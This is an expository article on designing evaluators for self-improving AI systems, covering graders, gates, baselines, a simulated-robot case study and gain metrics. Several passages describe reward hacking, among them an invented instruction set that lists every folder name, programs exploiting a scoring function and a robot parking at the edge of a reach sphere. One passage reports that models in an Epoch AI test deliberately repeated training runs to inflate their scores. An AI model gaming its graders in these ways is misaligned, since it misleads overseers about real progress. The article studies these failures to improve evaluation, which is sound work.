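# Evaluation design as the main engineering difficulty in learning systems

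## Learning loops and the parts that judge them

Evaluation design in machine learning means building the mechanism that determines whether a system has learned anything. A learning system changes with experience. A spam filter adjusts to the mail it processes, and an assistant built on a language model (a program trained to continue text) may revise its notes after each job. In both cases, something other than the changing part has to determine which changes are improvements.

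The idea of treating this judging part as a separate component predates current AI systems. In 2012 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos divided machine learning into representation, evaluation and optimisation. Representation is the formal language in which a learner expresses what it learns, and it limits what the learner can learn. Evaluation is a function that separates good candidates from bad ones. Optimisation is the method of searching for a candidate that scores highly on that function. Domingos remarked that most textbooks are organised by representation, which makes the importance of the other two components easy to overlook.

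### The loop

Most current learning systems run some version of the same cycle. The learner attempts a task or proposes a change to itself, and a grader scores the result. A rule then keeps whatever scored better, or shifts the learner towards it, and the next cycle starts from there.

In reinforcement learning, the cycle alters a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, starts from the observation that for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate how to reach the right result, but a program can check the result, for example by running tests on a software patch. The model makes its own attempts, the program grades the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several answers to the same question. *Probe with Participation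 Trophies* (2026) gives the example of four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. The update favours the first and third answers and discourages the other two. If all four had earned the same reward, none would differ from the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

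Evolutionary search follows the same cycle but changes programs instead of weights. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system of this kind, by comparing it to ordinary trial and error. Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. The mathematician could start with a random network, add or remove one line at a time, and keep the changes that raise a score, here the number of lines minus a penalty for forbidden shapes. AlphaEvolve does the same with programs that construct such objects or search for them. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, code that the user typically supplies runs each new program and returns a score, and the higher scorers become the parents of the next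 generation. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve in reinforcement learning terms, with the program as the state, an edit as the action and the score as the reward.

Agents that rewrite their own prompts or code also fit this pattern. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) report experiments in which a language model improves its own instructions for tasks such as classifying bank customers' queries. In each generation, the model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four failures, then produces four rewrites. The loop scores each rewrite on a small set of examples and, in its simplest version, adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction.

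*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these changes to an agent with a single formula. It writes the agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is everything around the model (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). An update produces the next pair from the agent's past configurations and a signal that comes from running it. Weight training changes only θ, while a self-editing agent changes only Σ. Information that a model discards after a task is part of neither, so a model that adapts within a conversation and forgets afterwards has not improved itself in this sense.

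At least one system, ELITE, is a partial exception to the cycle. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, call the usual pattern "evaluate-and-select" and point out that testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs. ELITE skips those runs. It writes several modifications of the same coding agent, inspects the code for mechanisms that work together, and builds one descendant from them. On 60 software-engineering tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, close to the 86.7% and 88.3% of two systems that do score their candidates. But ELITE still checks that each version compiles and runs, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed the validity checks. They also needed the benchmark to find out that the method had worked. ELITE saves a great deal of computing by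 moving most of the evaluation out of the loop, but someone still has to do that evaluation.

### The parts, in an invented example

A mail-order shop might use an agent to sort customer messages into six folders, such as refunds, deliveries and faulty goods. The agent consists of a language model, a page of written instructions, and some code that fetches each message and files it. The instructions and code form the *scaffold*, which means the prompts, tools and code around a model that let it act as an agent. The *learner* is the part of a system that changes with experience, such as weights, memory, prompts, skills or code. Here it is the page of instructions, which the agent may rewrite.

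The shop's staff have sorted 440 old messages by hand. Forty of these make up the *selection set*, the tasks whose scores determine which changes the loop keeps. The other 400 are the *held-out set*, which nobody uses for any choice during learning. A *grader* is whatever scores a single attempt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes between code, model and human graders. The shop's grader is a short program that awards a point when the agent's reply contains the name of the folder the staff chose.

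In each round, the agent writes four new versions of its instructions and the grader scores all four on the 40 messages. A *gate*, the rule that accepts or rejects a proposed change, adopts the best version if it beats the current one. The *evaluator* is everything used to judge the agent's work: the tasks, the grader, the gate, the baselines and the timing of the measurement. Engineers often call both the evaluator and the scaffold a "harness", which can cause confusion because the scaffold helps the agent do the work rather than judging it.

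After 20 rounds the invented results look like this:

| | 40 selection messages | 400 held-out messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 70% | 70% |
| Instructions after 20 rounds | 90% | 78% |
| Original instructions, nine answers per message, most common answer counts | not run | 77% |

The shop's log shows an improvement of 20 points, but only 8 of them carry over to messages that weren't used to choose the instructions. *Inflation* is a system's score on the selection set minus its held-out score, and for the final instructions it is 12 points. Hu and Tang's main study found similar inflation, with loops that reused 16 selection examples reaching 13 to 20 points by the end.

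The *stateless baseline* is the same system on the same tasks with no accumulated experience. Here, it is the agent with its original page. *Gain* is the score with accumulated experience minus the baseline score, so the agent has gained 8 points on the held-out messages.

The last row of the table is a *budget-matched baseline*, a comparison system that uses the same amount of compute, attempts or money without learning. Twenty rounds of four versions on 40 messages take 3,200 runs of the model, and testing the final instructions on the held-out set takes another 400. Ignoring the small amount of compute needed to generate the rewrites, the same 3,600 runs would be enough to answer each held-out message nine times with the original instructions. If the most common of the nine answers is right 77% of the time, 20 rounds of learning are one percentage point more accurate than repetition.

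### Three decisions in every evaluator

The shop can truthfully report an improvement of 20 points, 8 points or 1 point from the same run, depending on what it counts as learning, when it measures that learning, and what baseline it compares against. Every evaluator reflects a choice on each of these, even if its designer never considered them.

The first decision separates a better score on familiar messages from better sorting in general. The second matters because learners and their surroundings both change. If the shop changes its delivery company in spring, instructions that worked in winter may misfile half the complaints. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a change of this sort in a test where an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more reward for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, table names and column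 formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false. Measuring just before the change favours an agent that has memorised the old layout, while the result afterwards depends on how readily the agent discards it.

Asawa and colleagues note that a generally strong system can earn high reward without learning at all, while a weaker one can improve steadily and still end up lower. Their baseline for each system is therefore the same system started fresh on every question. The shop may care more about the budget-matched comparison, where the better choice depends on how many messages are left to sort. Generating nine answers per message makes every message cost nine times as much, whereas the shop pays for the rewritten instructions only once. Repetition is a serious alternative for a few hundred messages, but over a million, the lower running cost of the rewritten instructions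 outweighs the single-point difference.

### Why a score is only a proxy

The shop wants each message to reach someone who can deal with it, but its grader checks for a folder name. Such a score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and some gap between the two is normal. Domingos similarly pointed out that designers of ordinary classifiers want accuracy on cases nobody has collected yet, so error on the training examples can only be a surrogate.

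The gap matters more once a loop starts choosing by the score. The score of one version of the instructions is q + e, where q is how well it really sorts messages and e is the measurement error. The gate receives only the sum, so when it picks the highest-scoring of several versions, it tends to pick a high q, as intended, but also a high e. *Selection pressure*, the strength with which a process favors whatever scores higher, acts on both terms. If the agent wrote 40 versions per round instead of four, the winner would probably be better, but its score would probably be more misleading.

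Some of e is luck, because a wording may happen to suit the 40 messages in the selection set. Fresh messages expose this error and larger sets reduce it. The grader can also be at fault. The shop's program awards the point if the right folder name appears anywhere in the reply, so instructions that tell the model to answer every message with all six names would score 40 out of 40 without sorting anything. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. The held-out set would not expose the fault, because the same program grades it and would give the agent 400 out of 400, with an inflation of zero.

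Real graders have failed in much the same way. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the function that scores its programs, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians who used the system, reports that some programs raised their score by returning data of an unexpected type, which the function mishandled. Graders can also reject good solutions. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because the model found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

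The learning rule does not correct for errors in the rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* includes a training condition in which a fair coin flip replaces the check for correctness, and the update formula processes those rewards exactly as it would real ones. Even an accurate automatic check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes.

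### The claim in a strong and a weak form

If a learning loop can improve only what its evaluator measures, the evaluator should be designed carefully, but this doesn't tell us how much of the engineering work it takes. The strong claim is that evaluation usually takes more engineering work than any other part of building a system that learns, and the weak claim is that it can do so under identifiable conditions.

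*EvalResearchBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can design evaluations, separates the one-time cost of building an evaluator from the cost of running it on each new candidate. A grader that took an afternoon to write can still be very expensive to run. The M × N runs of a self-improvement loop are mostly a computing cost, whereas the claim about engineering difficulty concerns the labour of designing, building and repairing the evaluation apparatus.

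Some practitioners come close to asserting the strong form from experience. *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?*, an entry in a guide to evaluating AI products, reports that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on its writers' projects. That figure includes the time people spent reading failures, which, according to the guide, is likely to take more time than building automated checks.

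Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim. Bäuerle and colleagues, however, describe in-house experts who spent many months learning how to pose problems so that the system would pursue valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if the months went into general know-how and the hours into applying it to each problem. On that reading, evaluation took little time per problem but a long time to learn, and whether the strong form looks right depends on whether one counts the learning time.

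For the weak form, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offers a useful list of conditions. It argues that training an AI system on a task is easy to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Where these properties are missing, one would expect building the evaluator to take more of the work. The essay adds that people can often create them in advance by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. A check that is easy to run may therefore depend on work that somebody else has already done.

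According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), a grader for office work done through software tools often has to inspect the files or database records that the agent leaves behind, because the agent's closing message is not enough to show whether it did the job. The right items must exist in the right place with the right contents, and everything else must be unchanged. Physical tasks can require even more work. In the household-robot project described in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), people made 113 repairs to the testing apparatus over 123 rounds.

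## How much of the engineering work goes into evaluation

The household-robot project is a good test of the strong claim because, for each of its 123 rounds, Wang lists the changes that AI agents proposed, the ones that passed their tests, and the faults that people found in the apparatus around them. Over the whole run, people made 113 repairs to that apparatus, while the agents got 57 changes to the robot's skills accepted. The ratio is about two to one, but it doesn't measure how much engineering work the repairs and changes took.

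### The robot study

Wang wanted to test whether a robot could improve itself the way coding agents now improve software, with no person writing robot code. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, worked in a simulated kitchen. Its main task was to carry mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge, after moving anything already on that shelf to another shelf. The task takes about fifteen steps, and the condiments start outside the robot's view.

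A task program lists the steps of a task and what each should achieve. The steps call skills, such as finding an object or moving the arm, and the skills can call external models that pick out objects in an image or plan a motion. Three agents, all running OpenAI's GPT models, maintained this software. One wrote the task programs. Another rewrote skills after analyzing records and camera images of each failure, and could have the third find and install an external model.

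In each round the robot usually attempted the task in four scenes. A grader with access to the simulator's exact state judged every step and returned a short diagnosis, such as "wrong region" or "no grasp contact". The skill-writing agent then proposed a change, and the gate replayed the recorded failure with the new code. If the change passed, the gate compared the old and new versions in fresh scenes and on a held-out task. A round took one to three hours, or several hours more when the agents were researching models. The run lasted several weeks.

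People could repair the apparatus around the robot, which Wang calls the harness, but could not write a skill, a task program or the code that connects an external model. The harness is broader than the evaluator because it includes the agents' memory of earlier attempts and the description of the robot's motors, as well as the graders and the gate.

The robot attempted the fridge task 486 times and never succeeded. Wang later added two simpler tasks. Moving an item from the counter to a cabinet failed all 256 times, and moving one to the sink succeeded 14 times out of 230. In nine of those 14 successes, an intermediate step had failed, typically because the gripper opened in the wrong place, and the object happened to fall into the sink. Meanwhile, the agents made 847 proposals and registered 20 different external models. In the last 21 rounds, attempts in three of the four fridge scenes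 still failed at finding the top shelf, and those in the fourth failed at the grasp.

### Three conditions for a useful change

Wang explains the gap between accepted changes and actual progress with three conditions, called representability, expressibility and resolvability.

Representability means that the agent receives a correct description of the failure. In the first rounds, the skill for finding objects identified lookalikes as the condiments with high confidence, and the agent kept adjusting how the skill ranked its candidates. People then repaired the grader so that it reported when the target was out of view, and the agent requested a model for choosing new viewpoints. The agent found that this model wrongly marked the robot's starting position as occupied. It requested a repair and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot searched for objects that it couldn't see.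 The agents ran on the same GPT model before and after the grader was repaired, so the better diagnosis is a likely explanation for the improvement, although people made other repairs in those rounds too.

Expressibility means that a fix exists among the changes the agent can make. The robot's image models could find shelves, but none represented which shelf was the top one. The agent could only write code, so it approximated "top shelf" with geometric rules. The skill for finding regions grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts on two recorded failures, the rules corrected one every time and never corrected the other. Wang then tried a vision-language model, which interprets an image and a sentence together, and it located the top shelf correctly in all four recorded views tested. The agents turned to such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's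 skills never called the ones the agents installed.

Resolvability means that the gate can tell a better change from a worse one in the situations where the change matters. Long tasks make this difficult. If p_j is the chance that step j succeeds once the robot has reached it, the chance of completing a task of m steps is the product of all the p_j. An improvement of Δp_j in one step then changes the task's success rate S by

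ΔS = (p_1 × … × p_{j−1}) × Δp_j × (p_{j+1} × … × p_m).

Suppose a task has fifteen steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, so the whole task succeeds 21% of the time. Making the tenth step perfect adds about 2.3 percentage points, which is the chance of reaching that step (0.39) times the improvement (0.10) times the chance of finishing after it (0.59). The change is also hard to test, because only 39% of attempts reach the tenth step.

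The fridge task was much worse. From round 66 onwards, 57% of attempts failed at the first step and only 0.9% passed the first five. If a gate always started the task from the beginning, only about one run in 110 would test a change to the sixth step. In round 118 the agents produced a better grasp, which won comparisons in unseen scenes and won again when the gate repeated the trials. But the robot's next 60 attempts across its three tasks all failed.

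According to Wang, software development meets all three conditions with almost no extra work. A failing test points to its cause, the fix lies in the code the agent edits, and rerunning the test takes few resources. This fairly describes software with a good test suite, but plenty of software does not have one.

### Faults in the judging apparatus

The grader counted the robot as parked within reach of an object if the object lay inside a sphere around the base of the arm. But an arm's real reach depends on its joints and on whatever is in the way. The robot's approach skill learned to stop with the target on the sphere's surface. In 276 recorded successes, the target was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres away, under a limit of 0.85 metres, and the grasps that followed could not reach it. Wang does not count this as reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent met the grader's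 condition. It does qualify under a definition that requires only a good score without the intended result.

The robot also had a torso lift that would have brought the top shelf within reach, but the description of its motors left it out. The skill-writing agent reported 34 times that this description was incomplete. The stated speed of the wheeled base was 0.0016 metres per control step, but the measured speed was 0.037, about 23 times higher.

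The gate had a different kind of fault. Its replay test required a change to rescue at least 60% of the recorded failures of the kind it was meant to fix. Most problems had only one or two recorded failures, and for those problems a change had to rescue every failure to pass. A change that rescued one of two never reached the gate's further tests on fresh scenes. Over the run, the gate rejected 119 changes that had rescued at least one recorded failure.

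Elsewhere the gate was too lenient. When the old version of a skill already did well in the fresh scenes, the required improvement fell to zero. Between rounds 40 and 65, the gate accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost a comparison and had passed only on failures the agent had already studied. The comparisons were also noisy. Of 36 pairs of trials in which the old and new versions had given different results, 16 did not show the same difference when the gate ran them again.

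A fault in the agents' memory blocked the most promising solution to the top-shelf problem. The skill-writing agent could request a new external model in either of two places. For much of the run, the software treated requests in one of those places as robot code, tested them, found that they did not help the robot, and recorded them as failed attempts. This happened to 88 proposals, 46 of which concerned finding regions of the fridge. The agent later read this history and declined 15 times to work on the problem, citing a request that nobody had acted on. People eventually gave every idea in the memory a status, such as pending, never run, or tested and rejected, and only "tested and rejected" counted against an idea.

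The agents also ran out of new evidence. The simulator was deterministic, each task reused the same four scenes, and the program-writing agent kept its best old programs. From round 90 to round 102, the fridge and cabinet attempts ended exactly the same way every time. The skill-writing agent kept receiving problems it had already seen more than twenty times.

### How much weight 113 repairs can bear

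The two-to-one ratio of repairs to accepted changes is a poor measure of effort. Of the 57 accepted changes, 22 (39%) won no comparison, so a stricter gate would have raised the ratio without anyone doing more work. The repairs also vary in size. One replaced the test for reachability, while others dealt with a timeout on a graphics processor or with finding the coding tool's program file. Wang does not report how many hours the repairs took. At an hour each, the 113 repairs would take one person about three working weeks, and at a day each they would take more than five months.

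The project's rule against people writing skills also meant that nearly all of their work during the run had to go into the harness. An engineer without that restriction might have connected a vision-language model to the robot in the first week and left the gate unchanged for longer. The count also excludes the work of building the first version of the system.

Many of the repairs were made outside the evaluator. Wang sorts most of them into what the agents were told, what they remembered and what they were rewarded for, and only the last is clearly a matter of evaluation. The description of the motors would have needed correcting even if a person had been writing the skills. The memory fault is harder to classify, because it began as a clerical error but resulted in a recorded verdict on ideas that nobody had tested.

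This was also a single run in one simulated kitchen, with no control group. Of the agents' 57 accepted changes, 50 came in the first 73 rounds and seven in the remaining 50 rounds. People tightened the gate after round 73, but Wang also switched the agents to a different GPT model, at a lower reasoning effort, from round 76. Either of these could have reduced acceptances, and so could the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

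Fixing the harness was not enough for the robot to solve the task. One of Wang's three main lessons concerns image models that cannot represent relations such as "top", and another concerns long chains of skills that mostly fail at the start. The first problem is mostly a matter of which models the robot uses. The second is partly an evaluation problem, since a gate could begin its tests halfway through a task. Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck, but concedes that a different agent or more compute might have solved the task.

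The study still supports the weak claim. The last repairs followed round 112, several weeks into the run, so the evaluator and its surroundings continued to need work after setup. The faults also determined which problems the agents worked on and which of their ideas survived.

### What a bottleneck is

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves. They find the same bottleneck in every branch of the field, the reliability of the signal used to measure improvement. Training a model on its own output works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but tends to degrade elsewhere.

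Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers first among these signals, followed by tests and other feedback from running code, then learned judges such as a second language model, and finally a model's own confidence. They observe that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement use signals near the top of this ranking, but describe this as a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". One experiment they cite comes closer to a measurement. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made that amount rise again.

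A bottleneck in this sense is whatever limits the result, however little time people spend on it. A laboratory can be limited by having too few microscopes even if nobody there works on microscopes. Similarly, an unreliable grader can limit a learning system whose designers spend almost no time on the grader. Designers may also get a reliable grader without any work of their own because somebody else built it.

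The survey contains some evidence about labour. Chen and colleagues point out that checking final answers takes almost no labour, whereas grading the intermediate steps of a solution has required substantial human annotation. They see lasting value in grading the steps, because a corrected procedure remains useful on later problems while a checked answer helps with only one. The survey classifies 318 of its 1,250 papers as evaluation papers, but this count is a poor guide to effort because the survey included an additional search specifically to find more of them.

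### Where grading is cheap

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to the strong claim. In a proof language such as Lean, a computer checks every step of an argument. Once someone has stated a theorem formally, the same checker can grade any number of attempted proofs, and it rejects a false step however convincing the argument sounds. As Chen and colleagues note, a system that trains itself on theorem proving can keep training indefinitely without accepting a false improvement.

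The remaining evaluation work is stating the theorem correctly. A checker confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written, so it will also accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem. For a well-known conjecture whose terms already have formal definitions, a specialist may need little time to get the statement right. In a new area, someone may have to write the definitions first. In both cases, the designer of a theorem prover can use an existing checker and put most of the effort into the search for proofs.

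Something similar happens when a project uses existing benchmarks. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent improves a smaller model by changing its training data, training settings and scaffold. Ready-made services train, run and score the model, so the agent doesn't have to build any infrastructure. With a budget of $500 for each benchmark, the best agent raised the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 17.67% to 50.33%. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 31.67% to 97.78%.

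The $500 covers the services used in one run, not the labour of building the platform, writing the benchmark problems or checking their answers. After each run, Meng and colleagues also check for overlap between the training data and the test problems and review how the agent behaved.

The learner can also take a lot of work to set up. Meng and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that gives agents a graphics processor and internet access but no starter code or training data, so every agent has to build a training pipeline before it can test an idea. They built RSIGym partly to remove that step. In a project that starts with a good benchmark and no training code, building the pipeline could easily take longer than any of the grading work.

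### Where ability, ideas or compute are the limit

A reliable score does not help much if the system cannot find anything that improves it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, which people had published too recently for either model to know about. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's improvement over a strong baseline. But Sol's method also slowed training, and at equal training time the part that counted achieved only 15%. Fable 5 found no improvement.

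The scoring still needed human checks, though. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better result, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result and exclude those gains. A tighter evaluator would have saved them time, but it would not have given the models the method they lacked. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method also failed to match it in full, which Owen and Bye take as a sign that models are limited in carrying out ideas as well as in having them.

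The models in that test at least had a score to aim for. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that such benchmarks cover only narrow tasks. It offers early evidence, from two case studies, that agents cannot yet do more open-ended research.

Chen and colleagues add a reason why better graders would not remove this limit entirely. Judging whether a proposed line of research is sound is evaluation, but coming up with the question, or noticing that an old one is no longer worth pursuing, has to happen before there is anything to grade.

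Compute is another candidate for the main engineering difficulty. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its model of that name, reports that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives some of the figures behind that finding. The company tracks its models' progress with an index built from 92 tests. After 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and computing power.

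Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, emphasised a different cause in an interview summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* on 30 November. He attributed the faster pace of development to AI systems that help to build their successors. The interview also covers Neon, a model released after the October report, so the two accounts may partly describe different periods. Neither includes an estimate of how much time staff spend on evaluation, but they show that a company can explain its progress by its spending on compute, or by its use of AI, without mentioning evaluators.

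Economists have not settled how much compute limits AI research either. Chen and colleagues describe a study of four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 in which two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In one version, more research labour could make up for a lack of compute. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced training runs, labour and compute were complements, so extra labour would achieve little without extra compute.

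### When evaluation takes most of the work

The strong claim is not true in general, because in some projects the evaluator already exists, and in others the hard part is finding anything for it to reward. The weak claim holds up better, and the cases suggest when it is likely to apply.

The amount of work that evaluation takes depends most on whether someone has already built a suitable check. The mail-order shop's staff already sort messages every day, and at 30 seconds each they could produce its 440 sorted messages in less than four hours. An agent that settles complaints might also need only a page of instructions, but to evaluate it the shop would have to decide what a good settlement is, follow up with customers, and find out whether a refund prevented a lost sale or only cost money.

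Evaluation also takes more work when the grader has to represent the physical world or interpret language. Wang's graders had to determine what an arm could reach and whether a point lay on "the top shelf", and early versions got both wrong. One failed to match "refrigerator" with "fridge" and accepted the front lip of the lower shelf as the top shelf. Each such judgement relies on a small model of the world that somebody has to test, whereas a proof checker applies rules that are complete from the start.

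Long tasks take more work to evaluate because the system may rarely reach the step being tested. To test a change to a robot's grasp, for example, someone has to construct scenes in which the robot has already found the object and parked beside it. Every step the designer wants to improve requires this extra engineering, which a short task with a single answer doesn't need.

Evaluation's share of the work can also rise because the rest of the work takes less time. In the robot study, AI agents wrote the skills and people maintained the apparatus used to evaluate them. The article on Google DeepMind reports a milder version of this division. AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still need human input, and a person reviews every change before release. If coding agents cut the time needed to build a learner from a month to a day, a week spent on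 its evaluator goes from a minor part of the project to most of it, even though the evaluator is no harder to build.

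## Defining learning as a measurable quantity

An evaluator needs a definition of learning that produces a number, and a final score alone doesn't show how much a system learned. The mail-order shop's agent sorted 70% of the held-out messages correctly before it had learned anything and 78% at the end, so most of its final score comes from the model the shop started with. Psychologists faced the same problem with animals and students long before language models, and their definitions are a good place to start.

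### Learning and performance

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what an observer can measure during training or just after it. The best-known case in which the two differ is a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik. They put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had always been fed, because it had learned the layout during the first ten days without making fewer errors than the unfed rats.

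Practising the same thing over and over usually raises scores during training, but spreading the practice out usually does more for retention.

De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors (2013), in *What is learning?*, compare two kinds of definition. A mechanistic definition treats learning as a change inside the organism, which may or may not show in its behaviour. This covers the rats, but it is hard to apply because it is hard to check whether the right internal change has occurred. A functional definition treats learning as an effect of experience on behaviour. In the version they propose, learning means changes in behaviour, not necessarily improvements, that result from regularities in the environment. Jumping at a single loud bang doesn't count, because one bang is not a regularity. The regularity can come long before the change in behaviour, so the rats' ten days of exploration do count.

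On this view, "it learned" is a causal claim that attributes a change to regularities in the environment rather than to fatigue, motivation or genes. An observer has to infer this from evidence that others may dispute. De Houwer and Sean Hughes later extended the definition from organisms to systems in general. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, one reason was that different systems probably store information differently, which makes it hard to compare them by their mechanisms.

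The internal change is easy to check in software but not very informative. Anyone can compare an agent's notes before and after a job, but the notes may double in length without changing any of the agent's answers. The causal claim is much easier to test in software than in animals. Tolman and Honzik needed separate groups of rats because they could not run the same rat with and without its ten days of exploration. An engineer can copy an agent, delete the copy's memory and give both the same task.

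*Born to Learn* (2017), a review of research on evolving neural networks that learn, quotes the usual definition of learning in machine learning. A program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T as measured by P improves with E. The designer therefore has to specify the experience, the tasks and the measure. The definition does not specify how to show that the experience caused the improvement, but comparing the program with a copy that has no memory can help show this.

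### Gain and normalised gain

Continual Learning Bench, the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues that includes the 40 database questions, turns this comparison into a metric. Each of its tasks is a sequence of N problems. For problem t, the gain is

g_t = r_t(with experience) − r_t(stateless),

where r_t is the reward on that problem. The gain for the whole task is the sum over all N problems. Comparing problem by problem matters because some problems are harder than others. If the last ten questions happen to be easy, a system's rewards will rise even if it has learned nothing, but the stateless rewards will rise too and the gain will stay at zero.

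The benchmark's tasks pay rewards in different units, such as profit, prediction accuracy or database queries saved. To average across them, Asawa and colleagues divide the mean gain by the largest gain the system could have achieved:

normalised gain = (mean reward with experience − mean stateless reward) / (maximum − mean stateless reward).

The idea comes from education research, where a 1998 survey of about six thousand physics students used a similar measure. The shop's agent gained 8 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of 27%.

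Suppose the maximum reward on a task is 0.90. System A scores 0.30 without experience and 0.45 with it, a gain of 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. System B scores 0.68 without experience and 0.70 with it, a gain of 0.02 out of a possible 0.22, or 9%. A has learned more, so it is the better system to study when looking for a good memory design, although B still performs better and is the better choice for someone who needs the task done today.

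Normalised gain is sensitive to small errors when a system starts near the maximum, because the denominator is small. If the estimate of B's stateless score is off by 0.02 in either direction, its normalised gain could be anywhere from 0% to 17%. The same error would only move A's between 22% and 27%. Losses can also be far larger than gains, which cannot exceed 100%. A system that scores 0.85 without experience and 0.75 with misleading notes has a normalised gain of −200%, and one such task could dominate an average.

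A system can also achieve a high gain by starting badly. An agent instructed to consult its notes before every step may waste effort when the notes are empty, and part of its later gain will only make up for that waste. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures every system against the same reference, the stateless score of GPT-5.4.

### Tasks that leave something to learn

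A gain of zero is not evidence about a system if the task contains nothing to learn. Asawa and colleagues include a task in the benchmark only if it meets three criteria. The task must have headroom, meaning that any system starts well below the maximum and cannot close the gap with knowledge from its original training. Its problems must share a hidden structure that a system can discover and reuse. Early problems must also produce feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, that helps with later ones.

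These criteria rule out stringing together questions from an existing benchmark. Benchmark designers usually try to make their questions independent, so a strong model could answer all of them without learning anything from the earlier ones.

In one task that meets the criteria, an agent must work out from 90 scans of a frequency band which radio channels are in use. It must keep reporting transmitters even if they go silent for long stretches. A system that remembers earlier scans can include the silent transmitters, which any system limited to the current scan will miss, however capable it is.

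Two of the benchmark's authors reviewed each task. Two or three specialists in the relevant field then judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early steps would be useful later, and whether performance would measurably improve. Each specialist spent an average of only 2.14 hours per round of review. Designing each task from scratch presumably took more work.

The table shows nine of the twelve systems that Asawa and colleagues tested, all built on models released by April 2026. "Plain context" keeps the full history in the model's input. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes instead. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long conversations. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

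| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% ± 3.6 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
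| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% ± 3.0 |
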